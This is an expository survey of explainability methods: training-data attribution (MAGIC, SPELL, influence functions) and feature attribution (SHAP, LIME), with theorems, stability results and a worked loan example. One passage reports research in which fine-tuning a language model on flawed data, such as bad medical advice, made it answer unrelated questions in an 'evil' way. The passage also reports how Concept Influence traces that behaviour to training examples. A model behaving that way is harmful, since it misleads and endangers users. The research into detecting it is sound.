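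Ilyas and Engstrom, who developed MAGIC, removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data and retrained it with the same random choices. MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. The agreement weakened as they removed more data. An "exact" influence function computes the slope exactly, so its prediction can still differ from the result of retraining. In the loan example, it gives 0.08 for a defaulter, while retraining gives 0.089.

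MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the examples have small and regular effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and analyse only the later steps, but the method does not measure the effect of the examples used in those early steps.

The main drawback is that every prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use fewer passes by measuring a weighted combination of many predictions in each one, then reconstructing the individual scores. One of their two methods, MAGE, is designed to recover the scores themselves as closely as possible, and the other, SPELL, to predict the results of retraining. For 500 test images,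 SPELL with 100 passes reached a correlation of 0.45 with actual retraining, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 passes. On a small language model, SPELL reached 0.55 with a fifth of the passes, compared with almost 1 for the full set.

Near-exact attribution is harder for long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step until the numbers became too large for the computer, and 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but they predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.86 and 0.99. So far, near-exact attribution works for short runs, such as fine-tuning,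 and for short parts of long ones.

Lee and colleagues also compared scores for the same blocks of training text across runs that differed in their random choices or training settings. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09. Patterns by type of text did carry over. For example, worked arithmetic examples had large effects, both helpful and harmful, across runs. An accurate list of the most influential individual examples for one model can therefore be wrong for another model trained on the same data.

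## What each kind of explanation can and cannot tell you

We now have two explanations of the approved applicant's score of 0.8. SHAP divides the score among the applicant's features, and leave-one-out retraining traces it to past applicants.

| | Feature attribution (SHAP) | Training-data explanation (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the trained model | the application and the training procedure |
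| Varied | the answers on the application | the records of past applicants |
| Result for the 0.8 | job 0.35, savings 0.25, credit history 0 | each of eight repayers 0.022, each of two defaulters −0.089, the other seventy 0 |

We can't work out either result from the other. SHAP's scores don't show how much a single record matters, because they would be the same whether the lender held 10 or 1,000 records for every set of answers.

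Nor can SHAP's scores be worked out from the leave-one-out results. Twelve of the past applicants with a job but no savings defaulted. Suppose eight of them had repaid, four with a long credit history and four without. The model would then return 0.8 for everyone with a job, and SHAP's score for the savings would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The applicant could lose the savings and still get the loan. But the leave-one-out results would not change, because none of the eight gave the same three answers as the applicant.

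### Cost and privacy

Feature attribution usually needs only queries to the model, while a training-data explanation needs the training records and either retraining or access to the model's internals. The fastest alternative is to look for training examples similar to the input. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that similarity rankings agreed only modestly with influence rankings, so similarity does not closely approximate influence.

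Developers of large models may still rely on similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the inverse Hessian as intractable at its scale. Its system retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to the output's, and does not estimate the effect of removing them. However, Zhang and colleagues point to gradient-based work on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, so influence functions are not ruled out for large models.

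The two kinds of explanation also expose different people's data. A feature attribution describes the applicant's own answers, but a list of influential records would show the applicant that two particular people defaulted. Leaving out their names may not protect them if the records are detailed. The lender could instead report that eight of ten similar applicants repaid, but then nobody outside the lender could check the individual records.

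Feature-based explanations can also expose past applicants. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2024) describes a simple way to produce a counterfactual by picking the most similar case with the desired outcome from a set such as the training data. A refused applicant would then receive a real person's record.

### What an applicant can do, and what a developer can repair

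The refused applicant who has only a steady job can learn from a counterfactual explanation that savings would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.8, which gives the applicant something to work towards.

The score is 0.4 because six of the ten past applicants with the same answers defaulted. If the lender had wrongly recorded one of those six as a default, correcting the record would raise the score to 0.5 and the lender would approve the loan. Feature methods can't reveal this because they take the trained model as given. The applicant couldn't find the error either, because only the lender has the records.

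A developer can repair the faults that attributions and training-data explanations reveal. If an attribution shows that a medical classifier relies on patient IDs, the developer can delete that column and retrain. If a training-data explanation turns up a borrower whose outcome was recorded incorrectly, the developer can correct the label.

*RelatIF* (2020) reports that the training examples influence functions rank highest are often mislabelled, outliers or otherwise atypical, and that the same ones often recur for different inputs. These examples are useful to check when looking for data to repair, but they explain individual predictions poorly. RelatIF therefore measures influence while limiting how much an example may change the whole model, which favours examples more specific to the input being explained.

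### One formula, two sets of players

SHAP and Data Shapley both use Shapley's rule, but SHAP assigns shares to features and Data Shapley assigns them to training examples. In the loan example, SHAP divides the 0.6 difference between the applicant's score of 0.8 and the score of someone with none of the features. Data Shapley divides the 0.3 difference between the same 0.8 and an assumed starting score of 0.5. Each set of shares adds up correctly, but to a different total, and adding a feature's share to a training example's share would be meaningless.

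Zhang and colleagues pair LIME with datamodels in the same way. They also pair Integrated Gradients with TracIn, since both add up small effects along a path.

Shapley's rule can also use both sets of players at once. Liu, Just and colleagues (2023), in *2D-Shapley*, give a value to every cell of the training table, meaning one feature of one record. Let $h(R, F)$ be the performance of a model trained on the records in $R$ using only the features in $F$. The marginal contribution of feature $j$ in record $i$ is

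$$\bigl[h(R \cup i, F \cup j) - h(R, F \cup j)\bigr] - \bigl[h(R \cup i, F) - h(R, F)\bigr]$$

Each cell shows how much more a record helps when the model can also use a given feature, averaged over all orders in which records and features can join. Adding up a row gives the record's Shapley value, and adding up a column gives the feature's. The column totals divide the model's overall performance among the features, so they differ from SHAP scores, which divide the prediction for one applicant.

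Cell values can locate an error within a record. Liu and colleagues altered 15 ages in census data, for example by turning 18 into 81, and then inspected the cells in order of cell value, starting with the lowest. They found 80% of the errors within the first 1,800 cells. Finding a similar share with ordinary Shapley values took about four times as many inspections.

### What people read into an explanation

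Even an accurate explanation can mislead someone who fills in what it leaves out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) draws on psychological research into how people explain behaviour. People look for what prompted the behaviour, how the actor understood the situation, and what would have happened otherwise. If an explanation omits one of these, they tend to guess it, often by imagining how they would have reasoned themselves. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the model's later behaviour does not contradict what the person has come to believe about the model.

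In one example, a classifier sorts pictures of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is an influential training picture of a tiger. A reader may conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore.

The classifier then labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the explanation is the same picture of a tiger. With the cat, the reader looked for what it shared with the tiger. Now the reader may take the tiger as a contrast and ask why it counts as a carnivore when the lion doesn't. The picture doesn't show which reading is right or which property of the tiger mattered. The sign of an influence score would show whether the tiger supported the prediction, but not what the classifier had learned from it.

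The approved applicant's long credit history made no difference to the loan decision, since the model also returns 0.8 for someone with a job, savings and a short history. But all ten influential past applicants had a long history, so the applicant could reasonably make the same mistake and conclude that it helped.

Highlighted features are similarly open to interpretation. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with "Mexican" highlighted. One reader may take the word as naming a country and compare it with "Indian", while another may take it as a type of food and compare it with "fish". They will then expect different labels on other reviews, and they can't tell from the highlighting who is right.

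Jacovi and colleagues recommend stating the missing parts and letting people test their guesses on the model. In the loan example, one query is enough to show that the credit history doesn't matter. This is a good reason to offer both kinds of explanation together, since people can query the model to check what they inferred from a training example. However, the argument is based on imagined readers, so it shows which mistakes an explanation allows but not how often people make them.

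### Which part of which training example?

Another remedy is to highlight the part of the training example that mattered. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2022) does this for text. The method retrieves training examples that influenced a prediction and uses feature attribution to highlight the important words in them. The aim is to find spurious signals, such as the "9/10" that often ends a positive film review. A developer reading a list of long, influential reviews could easily miss the ratings, but would notice them if they were highlighted.

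An earlier experiment by the same group, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, shows why a list of training examples may not be enough. It used a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and that often wrongly predicts yes because the two share many words. For each of these mistakes, the researchers looked at the top-ranked training example. The average word overlap in these examples was 0.43 with influence functions, barely above the 0.40 for random examples, and as high as 0.56 with similarity search. The combined method can uncover signals like word overlap efficiently, but only if the developer has a challenging set of test cases where relying on those signals causes mistakes.

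Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend the idea to images. They first compare the gradients of a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$:

$$S(z, z') = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z')\bigr)$$

A high score means training on $z$ would reduce the error on $z'$. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so images with a large loss don't dominate the ranking. The method then calculates how the score changes with each pixel of the training image, and averages this over slightly noisy copies to get a clearer map. The map depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, it highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when the test image is labelled "dog".

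To test the maps, Bacha and George paired each of 50 test images with 20 helpful images that they had kept out of training. They kept only the most important pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. Keeping the most important 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The chosen pixels did significantly better than random ones at every level from 10% to 60%.

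The maps find useful pixels more often than chance would. But the loss fell further with the best 10% of pixels than with the best 20%, which suggests that masking an image itself affects the loss. Because the helpful images had not been used in training, the test shows what the network could learn from those pixels, not what it had already learned from them.

The maps are most useful when the cause of a mistake is missing from the test image. Bacha and George trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows, and added a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On these images, Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method for image networks, highlighted mainly the sheep. The combined method retrieved training pictures of sheep and highlighted the square in them. A developer might have noticed the squares from the retrieved pictures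 alone, or by running Grad-CAM on a few training images, so this case doesn't prove that the combination is necessary.

In the loan model, the answers that matter in a past applicant's record can differ from those that matter in the new application. Changing any one of the three answers in an influential repayer's record would move that record to another group and lower the new applicant's score to 0.778. The repayer's credit history therefore matters as much as their job and savings, even though the new applicant's credit history doesn't matter.

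### Tracing concepts and explanations to the data

The methods so far trace a single output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why influential training examples often share little more than wording with the input. It instead traces a concept, such as "evil", represented as a direction in a language model's internal numbers. The formula is the usual influence function, with the strength of the concept in place of the loss on the test case.

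Researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning a model on four data sets in which half of the examples were flawed, for instance because they gave bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four data sets. It took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, as long as ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that measures only how strongly each example expresses the concept took 57 seconds and often did about as well as influence functions. Concept Influence and the shortcut both require the developer to choose the concept in advance, so they can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of.

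We can also trace an explanation to the training data. The eight past applicants whose repayment would have lowered the SHAP score for savings had no effect on the approved applicant's own score, so an ordinary training-data explanation would leave them out. Artelt and Hammer designed a method to find such records. It recomputes the explanation after each small training step and attributes the change to the record used in that step.

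They applied it to the average cost of recourse, which is how much refused applicants would have to change to get a different decision. Using 1,000 German loan records and a smaller medical data set, they removed between 1% and 30% of the training records, starting with those that raised this average most, and retrained the classifier. The average fell in almost every case. When they instead removed the records that Data Shapley ranked as most important for performance, it often rose. Removing records by their method also made the classifier less accurate, but by less than removing Data Shapley's choices did. A lender that deleted the records their method picks out to make refusals easier to overturn could therefore get worse predictions.

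## What has been proved about the limits of feature attributions

Researchers have proved that, for complex models, even a careful reader cannot work out certain facts from SHAP scores alone, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant.

### One score for a rising and a falling output

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It returns 0.7 for an applicant who earns £40,000, and its average output over the background data is 0.5. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between these two numbers, so income gets 0.2. Any model with the same two numbers would give income the same score, however it responded to a slightly higher or lower income.

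| Model near £40,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 | Average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| falling | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| flat | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| rising, with other values at the ends | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

An extra £10,000 would help the applicant under the first model, hurt them under the second and make no difference under the third. The last model treats people earning £30,000 to £50,000 exactly as the first does, yet income gets a score of zero. The score depends on an average, in which the outputs for people earning £20,000 and £60,000 count as much as the outputs for people with incomes close to the applicant's.

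### The theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extended this observation to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, requires the scores to add up. Linearity requires that, when a model sums a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

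Linearity extends the example to models with many features. If we add separate effects of age and debt to any of the four models in the table, the score for income stays the same.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the background data must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in the ways the user wants to tell apart within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

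They state the main result as a limit on a statistical test. A user sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the user answers "falling" after seeing the scores $\phi$. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models that rise in one particular way near the input, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that fall in one particular way. If $\Phi(f)$ stands for the scores of model $f$, the user's success rates are

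$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

The symbol inf means the lowest value, so each rate describes the model on which the user does worst. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

To prove the limit, we pick a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. The user is then equally likely to answer "falling" for both, so the chances of being right about each add up to 1. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets the same total, with a 0.5 chance of being right about each model.

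The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says they prove that the two properties "cannot coexist", but SHAP has both.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Because the theorem is about the worst case, SHAP scores may still be a good guide to a particular trained model. But they can also fail on simple functions. The curve $x^2 - x$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, where its value is 0. If the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the curve's average is 0.6, so the score is −0.6 even though the curve is rising. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees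 with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

A user who knows more about the model can infer more from feature scores. If they know the model is linear, they can calculate a feature's slope exactly by dividing its score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the income example, knowing that the output never falls as income rises would rule out all four models in the table.

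A model's gradient at the input shows how the output responds to a small enough change in each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show even this, because their scores also depend on background data far from the input.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out how much a user must already know about a model to learn more from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some combination of predictions on other inputs that the user couldn't already rule out. SHAP is uninformative about a decision tree that may be arbitrarily deep, but becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. A gradient is informative only if the user knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change. An arbitrary counterfactual is uninformative about a sufficiently complex model, but the nearest one is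 informative because it guarantees that no closer input has a different outcome.

By this standard, an explanation is informative only if it lets a user rule something out with certainty. An anchor that is right 95% of the time is therefore uninformative about an arbitrarily deep tree, because any particular new applicants might all be among the exceptions. A loan officer would still find such a rule useful, so Günther and colleagues' results matter most where someone needs a guarantee, for example in a legal dispute. The researchers blame the complexity of the models rather than the explanation algorithms, and suggest telling users how robust the model is along with the explanation.

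### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained models behave as badly as the theorem allows, using five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 inputs per network. For each feature, they asked whether raising it would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by up to 10% of its range, then checked how well the attribution scores predicted those answers.

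SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Three other methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and a version of LIME that sampled close to the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The first question was a harsh test for SHAP, because the researchers took a high score to mean that raising the feature would help. That rule fails even for a linear model. Suppose every extra £10,000 of income adds 0.1 to the output and the average income is £40,000. Someone earning £30,000 gets a score of −0.1 for income, even though earning more would raise the output. The same problem probably explains why Integrated Gradients did better when its reference input had the lowest value of every feature instead of the average. No one is below the minimum,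 so for a linear model the sign of the score then matches the sign of the slope.

In practice, people read a positive score as "more of this would help", and the experiment is good evidence against doing so. It is weaker evidence that the scores contain nothing useful, because a user who also considered how the applicant compared with the average might have done better.

### Querying the model directly

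Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model to find out. For the refused loan applicant who has only a steady job, a single query with savings added shows that savings would help.

A continuous feature takes more queries. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 5% of its range ever increases the output by at least one percentage point, and we know that the output can't change by more than one point for each 1% of the range. If the output does rise by a point somewhere, it must be above its original value on at least a fifth of the interval. A random query in the interval therefore detects the increase at least one time in five, and a dozen queries detect it with a probability of about 93%. If the output never increases, no query will show an increase.

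The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, but this is too low if the change occurs only at the edge of the range. A known limit on how fast the output can change makes direct querying reliable, but not SHAP, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

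The lender can follow this advice because it can query the model. Most applicants can't, so the limits on what the scores alone reveal are an obstacle for them.

### When a decisive feature scores zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors criticise SHAP using a logical definition of which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. For the approved loan applicant, the only such set is the job and the savings, so the credit history is irrelevant.

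*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a model small enough to check by hand, which has two yes/no features and returns a number.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 in the last row. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, so the first feature is sufficient by itself and the second is irrelevant. To compute the SHAP scores, we treat all four rows as equally likely and average the outputs of the rows that match the feature values we know.

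| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| first | 1 |
| second | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

If the first feature joins first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of 0.25. If it joins second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, a contribution of −0.25. Its SHAP score is the mean of the two, which is zero. The second feature adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.25. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.75 to the irrelevant feature, even though the first feature guarantees that output.

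As in the income example, the cause is the model's behaviour on other inputs. The outputs in the top two rows are irrelevant to what the model does when the first feature is 1, but they affect the averages. If we replace them with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, the first feature still scores zero and the second scores $\alpha$, which can be any number.

Similar cases exist for yes/no classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, some classifier gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 61.75% of classifiers with four yes/no features. Extreme reversals were much rarer, occurring in just over 1,500 of more than a million combinations of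 a classifier and an input. In one, three relevant features scored about 0.12 each, while the irrelevant feature's score was considerably further from zero.

These counts weight every possible classifier equally, including many that no training procedure is likely to produce, so they don't show how often SHAP misranks features in real models. But the problem isn't limited to yes/no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two continuous features whose output equals the first feature near the input being explained. SHAP gives that feature a score of zero and the other a score of 0.5. The paper also constructs a continuous model with the same problem, even though there is a limit on how fast its output can change.

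### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics keep Shapley's rule and replace the value function. As Sarpong and Commey observe, the uniqueness theorem for SHAP leaves that choice open. The new function ignores averages:

$$v(T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } T \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the corrected score, a feature gets credit only when adding it makes an insufficient set of features sufficient. In the two-feature model, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0. For the approved loan applicant, the job and the savings each score one half and the credit history scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

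The corrected scores leave out information that SHAP provides. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against someone. They also don't reflect the size of an effect. The approved applicant's score would fall by 0.5 without the job and by 0.4 without the savings, but the two features get equal credit. And if changing any one of thirty features could alter the prediction, only the full set is sufficient and every feature scores one thirtieth, which is of little use to the user.

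No known algorithm computes the corrected scores exactly in time polynomial in the number of features. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling random orders in which to add the features. In their experiments, they set it to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with 98.5% probability. Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is harder, because sufficiency is a claim about every possible input. There are fast methods for some types of model, but for complex models nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs and treats a set as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample.

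This shortcut weakens the guarantee because values that occur only once cause the same problem as in conditional SHAP scores. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, income counts as sufficient even if the model doesn't use it. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not match the model.

On ten tabular datasets, nuSHAP's average time per explanation ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds, and SHAP's ranged from almost nothing to 28 seconds. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP averaged 49 seconds and SHAP averaged 281. However, nuSHAP reused inputs that SHAP had already sampled, so its times may not include the time needed to collect them.

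The two methods often ranked the features differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the top features, their average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset on irises, 0.37 for one on adults' incomes and 0 for the handwritten digits. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of the tests, which assumes that the corrected scores are the right standard. The experiment shows only that the two methods disagree. For the digits, the sample-based scores may themselves describe the model poorly, because they come from just under 3,000 sampled images of 784 pixels each.

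### A question about averages

SHAP's defenders can reply using the example of the refused applicant with a steady job but no savings. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all 80 past applicants serve as the background. The lender's model approves a quarter of them, so its average output is 0.25. With both features known, its output for this applicant is 0, so the scores must add up to −0.25.

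| | Job | No savings | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the logical definition the job is irrelevant, because the lender refuses everyone without savings. SHAP gives it a positive score because half of the applicants with a job are approved, compared with a quarter of all applicants. Both rows are correct. A loan officer could accurately tell the applicant that having a job generally improves the chance of approval, since that describes the averages behind the SHAP score. It would be false to say that the job affected this decision, and the SHAP score doesn't support that claim.

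Caraker and colleagues similarly point out that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model. For a model that adds up separate feature effects, each interventional score is exactly the feature's effect at its present value minus its average effect. Günther and colleagues regard this as the best case for SHAP. Even here, the score doesn't show what a different value would do, so the applicant can't tell from it what to change.

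Researchers have not always described the scores this way, which weakens the defence. According to Marques-Silva and colleagues, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's early work on Shapley explanations treated a score of zero as a sign that the feature contributes nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and co-authors, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. Near-zero values alone are not enough to support this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

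Attributions can cause a similar confusion when people use them to learn about the world instead of the model. Suppose a model predicts people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from their weight when dressed. The weight of the clothes may have no statistical connection with body weight, but the model needs it to make accurate predictions. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. Giving importance to the weight of the clothes is correct for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it would mislead a doctor who reads the scores as a list of factors related to body weight.

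## Repeated runs: how stable LIME and SHAP are

If a lender runs SHAP twice on the same loan application, the two explanations can differ. They can also differ if the lender retrains the model between runs or uses LIME for the second run. People call all three instability, but they have different causes and remedies.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation can mean |
|---|---|---|
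| Only the random draws | Model, input, method, settings | At least one run missed the value it was estimating |
| The input, slightly | Model, method, settings | The model treats the two inputs differently, or the estimate is noisy |
| The model, through retraining | Training data, input, method | The two models work differently, even if they are equally accurate |
| The method | Model, input | One method made an error, or the two measure different things |

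In the loan model, random draws can change how SHAP ranks the features. With all 80 past applicants as background, SHAP gives the approved applicant's job 0.2125 and their savings 0.1625. If the lender uses a random 20 of the 80 to save time, savings outrank the job in about one draw in five, because those 20 happen to include too many people with a job but no savings.

### Rerunning LIME

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "an unstable method by design" because each run draws new samples. The experiments suggest both descriptions are too general.

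In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 50 or 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often it chose each feature. For one document about cryptography, LIME chose the same three words in every run. For a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, LIME consistently chose race, age and three features of the defendant's record.

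On synthetic data, LIME's choice of features varied from run to run. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and within each group three of the eight features determined the label. LIME often chose the features that separated the groups instead of those that determined the label within the group. For one group, LIME chose the right features when the samples were drawn ten times closer to the input. Drawing more samples from the original area would not have fixed the problem.

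Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 20 times on a tumour classifier with 30 features and on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 hospital measurements, using 1,000 samples per run. They measured the variation between runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. It is 1 when the lists contain the same features and 0 when they share none. (Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME is a different method with the same name.)

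| Features compared | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top one | 0.61 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| top three | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| top five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same two leading features, but their order often changed between runs. For the sepsis patient, two runs typically shared only about two of their top five features. A doctor who ran LIME once could not have noticed this variation.

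S-LIME works by deciding how many samples are enough. LIME's Lasso step picks features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the error that remains. If two candidates are close, fresh samples could reverse their order. S-LIME therefore accepts the leading candidate only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two highest correlations, $n$ is the number of samples, $\hat\sigma^2$ measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample, and $Z_\alpha$ sets the required certainty. The factor of 2 is there because a rerun would have its own sampling error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME draws more samples and starts again. For example, if 95% certainty requires a gap of 1.645 on this scale and the observed gap is 1, S-LIME needs about 2.7 times as many samples.

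When two features matter equally, no number of samples can determine which ranks higher, so S-LIME stops sampling at a limit the user sets. The limit was 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for sepsis.

Tan and colleagues traced LIME's instability on images to the weighting that Ribeiro and colleagues had credited with making it robust. The weighting gives most altered images very little weight, so a few chance samples can determine the result. Across 100 photographs at the default kernel width, the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even after more than 2,000 samples. Switching off the weighting made the explanations more stable. GLIME, which draws its samples near the original image instead of weighting them afterwards, needed 200 to 400 samples to become stable.

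*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which add an interval to each score to show how uncertain it is. The 95% intervals computed from 100 samples contained the score computed from 10,000 samples 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many samples. Even at the least demanding level of precision, images of a handwritten 4 needed between 200 and 5,000 samples, so no single default sample size suits every image.

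Slack and colleagues also report that explanations of slightly different inputs became 53% more stable on average. This is probably because they sampled more often where the simple model's predictions were most uncertain. The intervals can't be responsible, because BayesLIME computes the same central scores as LIME from the same samples. A narrow interval shows that more samples would hardly change the score, but a weighted sum may still describe the model poorly.

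### Stability against locality

Widening the kernel also makes LIME more stable. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, ran LIME on a wavy curve at many widths. As the kernel widened, the coefficients varied less between runs, but the straight line fitted the curve less well. OptiLIME lets the user choose a minimum fit, such as an $R^2$ of 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it.

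The researchers tried this on a model of the risk of death for two people in an American health survey. An extra year of age added 3.56 points of risk for a 65-year-old but only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, and the explanation was less stable. One curve and two people are weak evidence for a general rule. Zhou and colleagues also point out that OptiLIME doesn't reduce the variation at any given width.

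The same trade-off appears when the input changes slightly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a continuous version of LIME, the explanation can change by at most

$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

per unit of change in the input, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples. Halving the spread doubles this limit. An explanation based on a wide area changes slowly because it averages over much of the model, including parts that have little to do with the applicant.

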